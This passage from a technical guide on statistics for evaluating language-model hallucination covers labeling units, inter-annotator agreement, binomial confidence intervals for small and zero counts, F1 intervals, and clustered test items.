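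A claim rate also depends on how the evaluator divides up the text and treats repetition. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 claims that an automated checker had rejected. Many were repeats, and grouping them left 160 distinct claims. The share that were true hallucinations was 47% (284 of 606) counting every occurrence and 37% (59 of 160) counting each distinct claim once.

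The best unit depends on what a user does with the output. An editor who checks every statement will want the claim rate, which shows how many corrections to expect. A patient who acts on an answer as a whole will find the response rate more useful.

### When people label a whole response

A common rule is that a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people follow this rule when they give a whole summary a single label. The benchmarks they used had no sentence labels from people, so five LLM judges labeled each sentence. Zhang and colleagues then compared the existing summary labels with two ways of combining the sentence labels. The strict rule counts a summary as unfaithful if any sentence is unsupported, and the average is the share of sentences that the source supports.

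The average correlated better with the summary labels than the strict combination did for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. If people followed the strict rule and the judges were accurate enough, the strict combination should have correlated better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people tend to accept a summary when most of it is right.

The two clearest results, on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, both have problems. HaluEval's "faithful" summaries are the original reference summaries, and the others are deliberately altered versions. Its labels therefore seem to come from how the dataset was built, which makes them weak evidence about readers. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences checked by hand were unclear or only fragments.

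Reading the summaries gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence. Excluding HaluEval, they agreed that 37 of the 51 flagged sentences they reviewed were unfaithful.

They found a similar pattern within single sentences, using two datasets in which people had labeled each sentence. For example, one sentence said a resolution was adopted unanimously, when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". All five judges found an unsupported claim in 13.9% of the sentences people had passed in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. Zhang and colleagues checked 20 of these flagged sentences and confirmed an error in nine. If that share holds for the rest, about one passed sentence in twenty contains an error, although 20 is a very small sample.

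A response-level rate based on people's overall impressions is therefore likely to be too low. Evaluators can avoid this by having people label each sentence or claim, then applying the strict rule themselves.

### Measuring agreement between labelers

A second person independently labeled 300 of the 900 answers in Valjakka and colleagues' study and agreed with the first on 271 of them, or 90.3%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected if both people had assigned their labels at random but at the same overall rates, pₑ:

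κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879), so the two people achieved about 81% of the possible improvement on chance. The implied chance agreement was about 50%.

Kappa is most useful when hallucinations are rare, because two people will then agree on most outputs by chance. Suppose two people label 100 outputs and each flags five, but only two of those are the same. They agree on 94 outputs, two that both flagged and 92 that both passed. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. If each had flagged about half the outputs, 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

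Some researchers also report AC1, a similar coefficient that is less sensitive to how rare a label is. *CrossHallu* (2026) compares a judge's labels with people's and reports 0.82 for both kappa and AC1, which is evidence that the prevalence of hallucinations isn't distorting kappa. In the example with 100 outputs, AC1 would be 0.93, far above the kappa of 0.37. Both are correct, but the raw counts are more informative because they show that the two people agreed on only two of the eight outputs that either had flagged.

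High agreement between labelers doesn't guarantee that they are measuring the right thing. Two labelers who both count every unsupported detail as a hallucination could agree perfectly and still greatly overstate how often a model says something false.

### A labeling procedure

The first step is to write down the criterion, including whether answers are judged on support or truth, which sources labelers may consult, what unit they label, and how they treat hedged answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. With that rule written down, kappa between two labelers was at least 0.94 for each of the 17 models tested. Examples help with borderline cases. In Valjakka and colleagues' guidelines, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination when the question is the capital of France, but "I am not sure" is not.

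Next, two people should label the same outputs without seeing each other's labels. They also shouldn't see an automated judge's labels, which *CrossHallu* withheld to avoid anchoring. If the test set has a few hundred outputs, both people should ideally label all of them. If that isn't practical, they can share a random subset, but a small one gives an imprecise estimate of agreement. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, two labelers shared 99 TriviaQA answers, and the interval for kappa ran from 0.62 to 0.94.

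The evaluator should calculate agreement between annotators before anyone discusses or changes a label, because agreement calculated afterwards would look better than it was. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic questions and answers, follows this order and then sends disputes to an expert in the subject. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was a hallucination and 0.80 for its detailed type. A small test is therefore likely to be more reliable with a yes-or-no label than with many categories of error.

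The rule for disputes should specify who decides and what that person sees. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that the share of hallucinated examples in one set of summaries rose from 51.9% to 56.2% after people reconsidered disputed labels. Those people could read a language model's reasons for its own label, and the study found that such reasons can influence decisions. The rise may therefore reflect both corrected mistakes and the influence of the model's reasons.

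Labelers also need an "undecidable" category, so that they don't have to guess. Ding and colleagues give the example of a summary saying that a factory was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. The grammar allows both readings, so even an expert couldn't tell which is meant. Labelers should note why a case is undecidable, because a missing source can sometimes be found later.

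### Reporting disputed cases

In the example with 100 outputs, the two labelers both flagged two and disagreed about six. Suppose a third person reviews those six and decides that three are hallucinations, two are sound and one is undecidable. The evaluator can then report four rates:

| Reading | Hallucinations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: only outputs that both labelers flagged | 2 | 2% |
| After review, undecidable output counted as sound | 5 | 5% |
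| After review, undecidable output counted as a hallucination | 6 | 6% |
| Strict: every output that either labeler flagged | 8 | 8% |

A good summary would be "5 of 100 outputs were hallucinations and one was undecidable; before review, the labelers disagreed about six". The hallucination rate in this sample is 5% or 6%, depending on the undecidable output. Without the reviewer's decisions, it could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and a reader who distrusts the reviewer can use this wider range.

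Of the 300 answers in Valjakka and colleagues' overlap, 29 were disputed, so the strict and lenient rates differ by 9.7 points. This is more than the 6.7-point difference they measured between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. A stricter labeler would probably flag more answers from both models, so the difference between them can still be meaningful, but an evaluator should calculate it under each reading.

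A strict standard of proof may also affect some kinds of error more than others. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, had a panel check suspected errors against a strict standard. The panel confirmed omissions, text under the wrong heading and plans recorded as completed actions at between a seventh and a fifth of the rate for the category it confirmed most often. Identifying any of these three errors requires judging what the note should have said. The categories came in broadly the same order under a more lenient review, so the strict standard was not the only reason for the difference. If one model mostly omits information and another mostly invents it, a strict standard could favor the first.

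None of these ranges is a confidence interval, because they leave out sampling error.

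## Computing the error range from a small count

Several formulas can turn a count, such as 8 hallucinations in 100 outputs, into a confidence interval. The best-known one is unreliable when there are few hallucinations.

### The Wald interval

The Wald interval takes the observed rate, p̂, and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. About 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, so the 95% interval extends that far on either side of the observed rate. For 8 hallucinations in 100 outputs, the interval runs from 2.7% to 13.3%.

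For 2 hallucinations in 100 outputs, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, but a hallucination rate can't be negative. With 100 outputs, the lower limit is below zero for any count from 1 to 3. If the evaluator finds no hallucinations, the standard error is zero and the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never hallucinates. Bowyer and colleagues show both faults in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

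These faults lower the interval's coverage. If a model's true rate is 2%, the chance that 100 outputs contain no hallucinations is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. When that happens, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. It also misses when the count is 8 or more, which happens in about one test in a thousand. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate about 87% of the time.

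When the true hallucination rate is 8%, the Wald interval contains it about 90% of the time. In almost nine out of ten misses, the whole interval lies below the true rate and so understates how often the model hallucinates.

A larger test set doesn't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs to 94.5% with 591 items, then drops to 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from tests that find exactly one hallucination, because their interval just reaches 0.5% with 591 items and falls just short with 592. Some textbooks allow the Wald interval when the expected count is at least 5, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to about 87.5% under that rule.

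### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, also uses the normal distribution but calculates the standard error differently. The Wald method calculates it once, at the observed rate. The Wilson method takes each possible true rate p in turn, calculates the standard error that p would produce, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

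Suppose an evaluator finds no hallucinations in 100 outputs. If the true rate were 3%, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the observed rate of 0% would be 1.8 standard errors away, so 3% stays in the interval. If it were 4%, the observed rate would be just over 2 standard errors away, so 4% is out. Solving for the exact limits, with z = 1.96 and k hallucinations, gives

( k + z²/2 ± z √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

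The middle of this interval is the rate the evaluator would have observed with about two more hallucinations and two more sound outputs. Adding these moves the middle away from zero, and the interval's limits never go below 0% or above 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself instead of the normal approximation. It excludes any true rate at which the chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or the chance of one at least as low, is under 2.5%. For 8 in 100, the upper limit is 15.2%, because at that rate only 2.5% of tests would give a count of 8 or fewer. The lower limit is 3.5%, because at that rate only 2.5% would give 8 or more. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but actual coverage is often well above that, which makes the interval wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative".

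A Bayesian interval also needs a prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, because updating it takes only addition. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the distribution after the test is

Beta( a + k, b + n − k )

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

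| Method | 8 hallucinations in 100 | 0 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2.7% to 13.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 4.1% to 15.0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.5% to 15.2% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 4.2% to 15.0% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 3.9% to 14.5% | 0% to 2.5% |

For 8 in 100, the last four methods agree to within about a point, so avoiding the Wald interval matters much more than picking the best alternative. The Wilson interval is a good default. At a true rate of 2%, it contains that rate for every count from 0 to 4, which happens in 95% of tests. Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 items. Arawjo simulated tests with fewer than 100 items, including pass rates of 2% and 98%, and made Wilson the default for yes-or-no scores in his evaluation software. Clopper-Pearson suits a safety case or a contract in which someone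 has promised at least 95% coverage.

The Wilson interval can also miss the true rate too often when that rate is extremely low. If the true rate is just under 0.18% and the evaluator tests 100 outputs, about 16% of tests find at least one hallucination, and every one of those tests gives an interval entirely above the true rate. This error makes the model look worse than it is, which is usually less dangerous than making it look better.

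### When the count is zero

An evaluator who finds no hallucinations mainly wants to know how high the true rate could still be. If it is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is an exact one-sided 95% limit. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

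The rule became popular in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a disaster. They restrict it to more than 30 cases and credit it to Hanley, who wrote about zero counts with Lippman-Hand in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact limit for three or more cases.

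| Outputs, none hallucinated | Exact one-sided limit | 3/n | Clopper-Pearson upper limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% | 97.5% | 79% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The two-sided limits are mostly higher because a 95% two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side. With a count of zero, the interval starts at 0%, so the true rate can't fall below it, but the upper limit still allows only a 2.5% chance of a miss. For Clopper-Pearson, this means replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula, which gives an upper limit of roughly 3.7/n.

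Either limit is valid if the evaluator chooses it before the test. If the evaluator plans a two-sided interval but switches to the rule of three after seeing a zero, the interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate on one side and up to a 2.5% chance on the other, so the real coverage can be as low as 92.5%.

The rule of three gives a pessimistic limit rather than an estimate, and adding several limits together makes the result even more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a system retrieves a document and then summarizes it, and each step made no errors in its own 100 tests. The limit for each step is 3%, so adding them gives a combined limit of 6%. But if each step really failed 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no errors in all 200 tests would be only about 0.2%. That chance rises to 5% when the combined error rate is about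 3%, which is the same as the limit for one step alone.

### Reports of zero hallucinations

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for his own biography and checked the facts himself. His labels are unusually reliable because he knows firsthand such facts as where he did his doctorate. Of the 33 models in the full results, 13 made no factual errors. Monperrus concludes that zero hallucination is achievable.

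Each model answered one prompt, once. If the unit is a biography, n is 1 and the one-sided limit on each model's hallucination rate is 95%. The rule of three would give 300%, which is meaningless. A model that put an error in half of all biographies would have a 50% chance of a clean result. The 13 clean biographies out of 33 are about what we would expect if every model had the same 61% chance of making at least one error. That is unlikely to be true, but we can't rule it out from the zeros alone.

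Counting individual claims would give a larger n. If a biography contained 20 claims and all were correct, the one-sided upper limit on the error rate per claim would be 14%. That limit is too low because claims in the same response are not independent. Repeating the prompt wouldn't help much either, because Monperrus set the models to give the same answer each time where that setting was available. A useful limit would require biographies of many different people.

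The conclusion is correct if it means only that a model can write one biography without an error, but one biography gives little information about how often a model does so. A model can also avoid errors by writing less, and gpt-5-nano, one of the 13, gave the shortest response of all the models.

Two other studies report zero counts with suitable intervals. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests whether models lose sight of the user's goal when giving advice, found no failures by DeepSeek-V3 in some sets of 65 responses. Its Wilson upper limit is 5.6%, compared with 4.5% for the exact one-sided limit. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which examines how models intervene to protect a user, collected 30 responses for each combination of model and setting. Where a behavior never occurred, its Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4%. All of the responses concern a single scenario, and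 the study says its intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios.

### Precision, recall and F1

The same formulas work for precision and recall, as long as n is the metric's denominator and not the size of the test set. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts, 300 of them positive, where n for recall is 300.

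If off-label outputs count as errors, the spam filter tested on 100 emails has a recall of 40/45 and a precision of 40/55. The Wilson interval is 77% to 95% for recall and 60% to 83% for precision. Using n = 100 for both would make the intervals much too narrow.

The problem is worse for a hallucination detector, because hallucinations are often rare. If a test set of 100 outputs contains five hallucinations and the detector catches four, its recall is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 38% to 96%.

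Many evaluations combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The strict counts for the spam filter are 40 true positives, 15 false positives, 5 false negatives and 40 true negatives, so F1 is 80/100, or 80%. Each true positive counts twice in this fraction, so it isn't an ordinary proportion, and the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas don't apply.

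Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method based on the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It has three steps:

1. Add 1 to each of the four counts, which corresponds to a uniform prior. The spam filter's counts become 41, 16, 6 and 41.
2. Draw several thousand sets of four probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters, and calculate F1 for each set.
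3. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

For the spam filter, this gives an interval from about 69% to 87%. The delta method, an approximation based on the central limit theorem, gives 71% to 89%. Like the Wald interval, it makes the model look better.

A common alternative, the bootstrap, draws new test sets of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the error range. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value too rarely, while the Dirichlet intervals came close to the intended coverage. Anglin also found that when 10% of the items were positive, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 items. Adding one item to each of the four cells before resampling, which is very similar to the first step of the Dirichlet method, brought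 coverage to about 95%.

### Sampling error and the counting rule together

The counting rule and sampling error both affect the spam filter's scores, and an evaluator can show the two in one table. Each cell gives the score and its 95% Wilson interval:

| | All off-label outputs counted as errors | All resolved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% (71% to 87%) | 88% (80% to 93%) |
| Precision | 73% (60% to 83%) | 81% (69% to 89%) |
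| Recall | 89% (77% to 95%) | 96% (85% to 99%) |

Changing the scoring rule moves each score by seven or eight points. The intervals under the strict rule are 16 to 23 points wide, so sampling error is the larger source of uncertainty in this test. With about 400 emails and the same proportions, the interval for accuracy would be eight points wide, equal to the effect of changing the rule, and in larger tests the choice of rule would matter more than sampling error.

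An evaluator with room for only one range can report the lower limit from the strict column and the upper limit from the generous one, which for accuracy gives 71% to 93%. This range should contain the true accuracy in at least about 95% of tests, however the off-label outputs are treated. Reporting the two intervals separately is better if there is room, because a reader can't tell from the combined range whether to ask for more emails or for a decision about "Promotional".

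### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem and uses them to compute Wald intervals. He argues that the theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions, and that the bootstrap is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response, and in its full title they advise against using the theorem for tests with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints".

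The simulations used 100 true success rates drawn at random from between 0% and 100%. For each rate, 200 test sets were generated at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap intervals also fell short of their intended coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it at every size.

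The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all success rates, most of which are far from 0% and 100%. Hallucination rates are often near zero, where the Wald interval performs worst. For someone evaluating a good model, the 87% coverage at a true rate of 2% is a better guide than the average.

The bootstrap has the same problem as the Wald interval. It only resamples outputs from the test set, so if none of them is a hallucination, no resampled set will contain one and the interval is again 0% to 0%. In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and he strongly advises against using them for fewer than 100 items.

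Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that the central limit theorem works well with thousands of questions, and neither paper recommends the bootstrap for a simple average. Miller would allow the bootstrap for complicated metrics, which could include F1, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it performs poorly for F1 on small sets. The more important disagreement is over the default method for tests of a few hundred questions or fewer. Miller illustrates his formula with HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which the theorem becomes safe. They argue that nobody can easily know this in advance, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets.

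The choice between the Wald and Wilson intervals hardly matters in Miller's illustration, where one hypothetical model scores about 84% and the two intervals differ by only about a point at each end. It would matter a great deal for a hallucination rate of 2% on the same number of questions. The Wald interval would then contain the true rate in only 84% of tests, slightly less often than with 100 questions, while the Wilson interval would contain it in 95%.

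Bowyer and colleagues make the better argument for hallucination rates, and their case is slightly stronger than they claim. Both papers discuss how many questions a test needs, but the expected number of hallucinations is a better guide. Brown and colleagues found that, at a true rate of 0.5%, Wald intervals contained the true rate only 89.8% of the time with 1,876 items, or about nine expected hallucinations.

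### The choice of prior

A standard objection to Bayesian intervals is that they depend on the prior, which matters most when the count is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 10 outputs with no hallucinations, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 28% with the uniform prior and 22% with the Jeffreys prior. After 100, the limits are 3.6% and 2.5%.

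The average of the distribution after the test depends even more on the prior. With no hallucinations in 100 outputs, it is 0.98% with the uniform prior and 0.50% with the Jeffreys prior, which correspond to about 98 and 50 expected hallucinations in the next 10,000 outputs. The paper proposes using an informative prior, which includes existing knowledge such as the results of tests on similar models. It also warns that using a cautious upper limit in place of an estimate can backfire when a later decision relies on it.

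Bowyer and colleagues reply that a uniform prior lets the test results determine the interval. They accept that an informative prior can make the interval narrower, but only if the information is right, and they note that evaluators often lack reliable information or can't justify a particular prior. They also tested the uniform prior on data it describes poorly, generated from models whose success rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the Wald intervals, and the excess width shrank quickly as the test sets grew.

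This reply is convincing for intervals, because at a true rate of 2% and 100 outputs, the uniform prior gives the same 95% coverage as the Wilson interval. It is less convincing for forecasts, because good coverage doesn't show whether to expect 98 hallucinations or 50. An evaluator who needs a forecast from a zero count should give the result under at least two priors, one of them based on earlier tests of similar models.

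## When test items are related or unrepresentative

The intervals in the last section assume that every output is an independent draw from the target population. Many test sets don't meet that assumption, either because several questions are about the same document or because the questions differ from the ones users ask.

### Ten questions about one document

Suppose an evaluator wants to use 100 questions to estimate how often a model hallucinates when it answers questions about contracts. The evaluator could write one question about each of 100 contracts. Writing ten about each of ten contracts is quicker, because someone has to read only ten contracts. But some contracts are harder than others. If one is badly scanned, the model may get most of its ten questions wrong for the same reason, and the evaluator learns little from the tenth question after seeing the first nine.

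The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. Anglin defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

ρ = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

The correlation between outcomes for questions about the same contract is 0 if the contract doesn't affect the chance of hallucination, and 1 if all questions about a contract have the same outcome. With a hallucination rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.3, a model that hallucinates on one question about a contract has a 36% chance (0.08 + 0.3 × 0.92) of hallucinating on any other question about it.

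If the outcomes of m questions about a contract were independent, each with variance σ², their total would have variance mσ². Correlation adds a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of questions, so the variance of the total is mσ² multiplied by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. For ten contracts with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 100 questions are worth about 27. If the evaluator observes a hallucination rate of 8%, the Wilson interval for 27 outputs runs from about 2% to 24%. Other ways of arranging 100 questions do better:

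| Contracts × questions on each | Design effect | Effective questions | Interval for an observed 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 4% to 15% |
| 50 × 2 | 1.3 | 77 | 4% to 16% |
| 20 × 5 | 2.2 | 45 | 3% to 20% |
| 10 × 10 | 3.7 | 27 | 2% to 24% |

More questions about the same ten contracts would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of contracts divided by ρ, which is 33 here, even with 1,000 questions.

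Grouping matters little when groups are tiny. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Prompts rarely repeat, so allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt increased the variance by less than 0.1% in almost every comparison.

### Correlations in real evaluations

Evaluators often give the same prompt to several models or run it several times. The answers to each prompt then form a group, even if every prompt is about something different. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, 120 prompts received 20 answers each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which measures sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports a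 within-prompt correlation of 0.17 for 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Those responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the study reports that its intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

Measurements for hallucinations are harder to find. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models. The correlation between answers to the same question was 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind and 0.83 for errors that could change a patient's treatment. Both figures come from a logistic model and apply to its underlying log-odds scale, so they shouldn't be used directly in the design effect formula.

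The raw results for the serious errors show a similarly strong correlation. The model with the fewest made them on 10 questions, and the model with the most made them on the same 10 and six others, which gives a correlation of about 0.76 between the two models. If it held for all five models, the 500 responses would give about as much information as 124 independent ones, and the interval for the overall rate of 13% would run from 8% to 20%. The published interval, which ignores the grouping, runs from 10% to 16%. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring rules, because most of the serious errors could be counted only on questions with a false premise.

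*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), another study of hallucination, also found that questions differ greatly in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 2.8 on the log-odds scale. A model that errs half the time on a typical question would err 94% of the time on a question one standard deviation harder and 6% on one a standard deviation easier.

Neither study measures the correlation between different questions about one document. An evaluator without a measurement from a similar test should calculate the interval for several values of ρ.

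### Problems from a few templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of grouping on real results. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems that its developers made from templates, each with many variants. Qiu had a small model attempt the problems, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from different numbers of templates:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
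|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because their formula uses only the score and the number of problems. With ten templates, the intervals missed the true score about half the time. Qiu warns that differences of 10 points or more between two models could then be noise.

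The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. For the median system, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. Even so, a test of 40 tasks from two repositories had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random, so it was only as precise as a random sample of about 26 tasks. A small correlation can matter this much because the design effect also depends on group size. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, warns that ignoring even very small correlations can cause large errors when groups are large.

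Both sets of results are accuracy scores. They show how badly grouping can distort an interval, but hallucinations on the same problems could be more or less correlated. The correlation also depends on the model, and mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the systems tested on SWE-bench.

Evaluators can estimate the correlation in advance from a pilot test or from earlier models' results. Using pilot data from 15 other source questions, Qiu predicted that the score would vary 3.49 times as much with ten templates as with 100, and the measured figure was 3.52. Those are medians over 20 trials, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. The simple design effect formula gave only 2.77, because it doesn't account for a 100-template test using a large share of the available templates. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical effect for 119 others to within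 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

The pilot's correlation can also be used to correct the standard error after the test. Qiu multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the grouped GSM-Symbolic tests and to about 95% on SWE-bench. The correction worked less well for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With ten templates, coverage for that score was only 76%. A rate that counts prompts with at least one hallucination in 16 runs could have the same problem.

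A cluster bootstrap resamples whole templates or repositories instead of single problems. It needs no pilot, but it fails when there are few templates or repositories. Its coverage was 85% with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. With one repository, coverage was zero, because results from a single repository can't show how repositories differ.

Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources, none of which appear in the main test. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot took more model calls than a single 100-problem evaluation, so it makes sense only for someone who plans several evaluations or already has the results.

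### Clustered standard errors

Without a pilot, evaluators have to estimate the effect of grouping from the test itself. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If s is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a sound output, s̄ is the observed rate, and c identifies the group, then

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

The sum covers every pair of outputs in the same group. A pair adds to the sum if both outputs are hallucinations or both are sound, and subtracts from it if they differ. If outcomes within a group are unrelated, the additions and subtractions roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

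Suppose the test with ten questions about each of ten contracts produces 8 hallucinations. If two contracts have two hallucinations each and four have one each, the clustered standard error is 2.4 points, close to the ordinary 2.7. If one contract has five and another has three, the clustered standard error is 5.3 points.

Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one. On RACE-H, with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. On MGSM, with 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. Squaring the MGSM ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between answers to the same problem in different languages. Miller suggests that evaluators report the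 number of groups next to the number of questions, so that readers can see when a large test draws on few sources.

The method is weak when the test has few groups, because it estimates the variation between groups from those groups alone. Ten contracts give only ten observations of that variation. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true rate too rarely in small tests. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian one contained it as often as intended at every test size. That method assumes that each group has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and it estimates both the overall rate and the spread of the group rates. However, the simulated data came from the model this method assumes, so its intervals could be less reliable on real data.

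A simpler approach is to average the outcomes within each group and treat the averages as the sample. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, did this with 42 groups of prompts. It calls this conservative, saying that the method assumes perfect correlation within groups. But if the groups are the same size, the method doesn't assume this, because the averages vary less when outcomes within a group are less alike.

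For the contracts with five and three hallucinations, this approach gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, about twice the ordinary one. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would put the lower limit below zero. The evaluator can instead square the ratio of the two standard errors to get a design effect of about 4.2, which reduces the effective sample to 24. The Wilson interval for a sample of that size runs from about 2% to 25%.

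If none of the 100 answers contains a hallucination, the clustered standard error is zero and the results can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the evaluator has to assume a value. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the hallucination rate is 3% if the correlation is 0, about 10% if it is 0.3, and 26% if it is 1.

Grouping can also affect whether a comparison looks significant. In *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chacón Sartori and García (2026) compared ways of selecting evidence for a model, using 200 questions from ten groups in each of two fields. All four of their main comparisons would have been significant under an ordinary binomial test. Under methods that allowed for the groups, three were significant at the usual 5% threshold, and only one remained significant after a correction for making four comparisons.

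### More runs or more prompts

Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group. If an evaluator runs n prompts K times each, the variance of the estimated hallucination rate is

Var = (V_prompts + V_runs / K) / n

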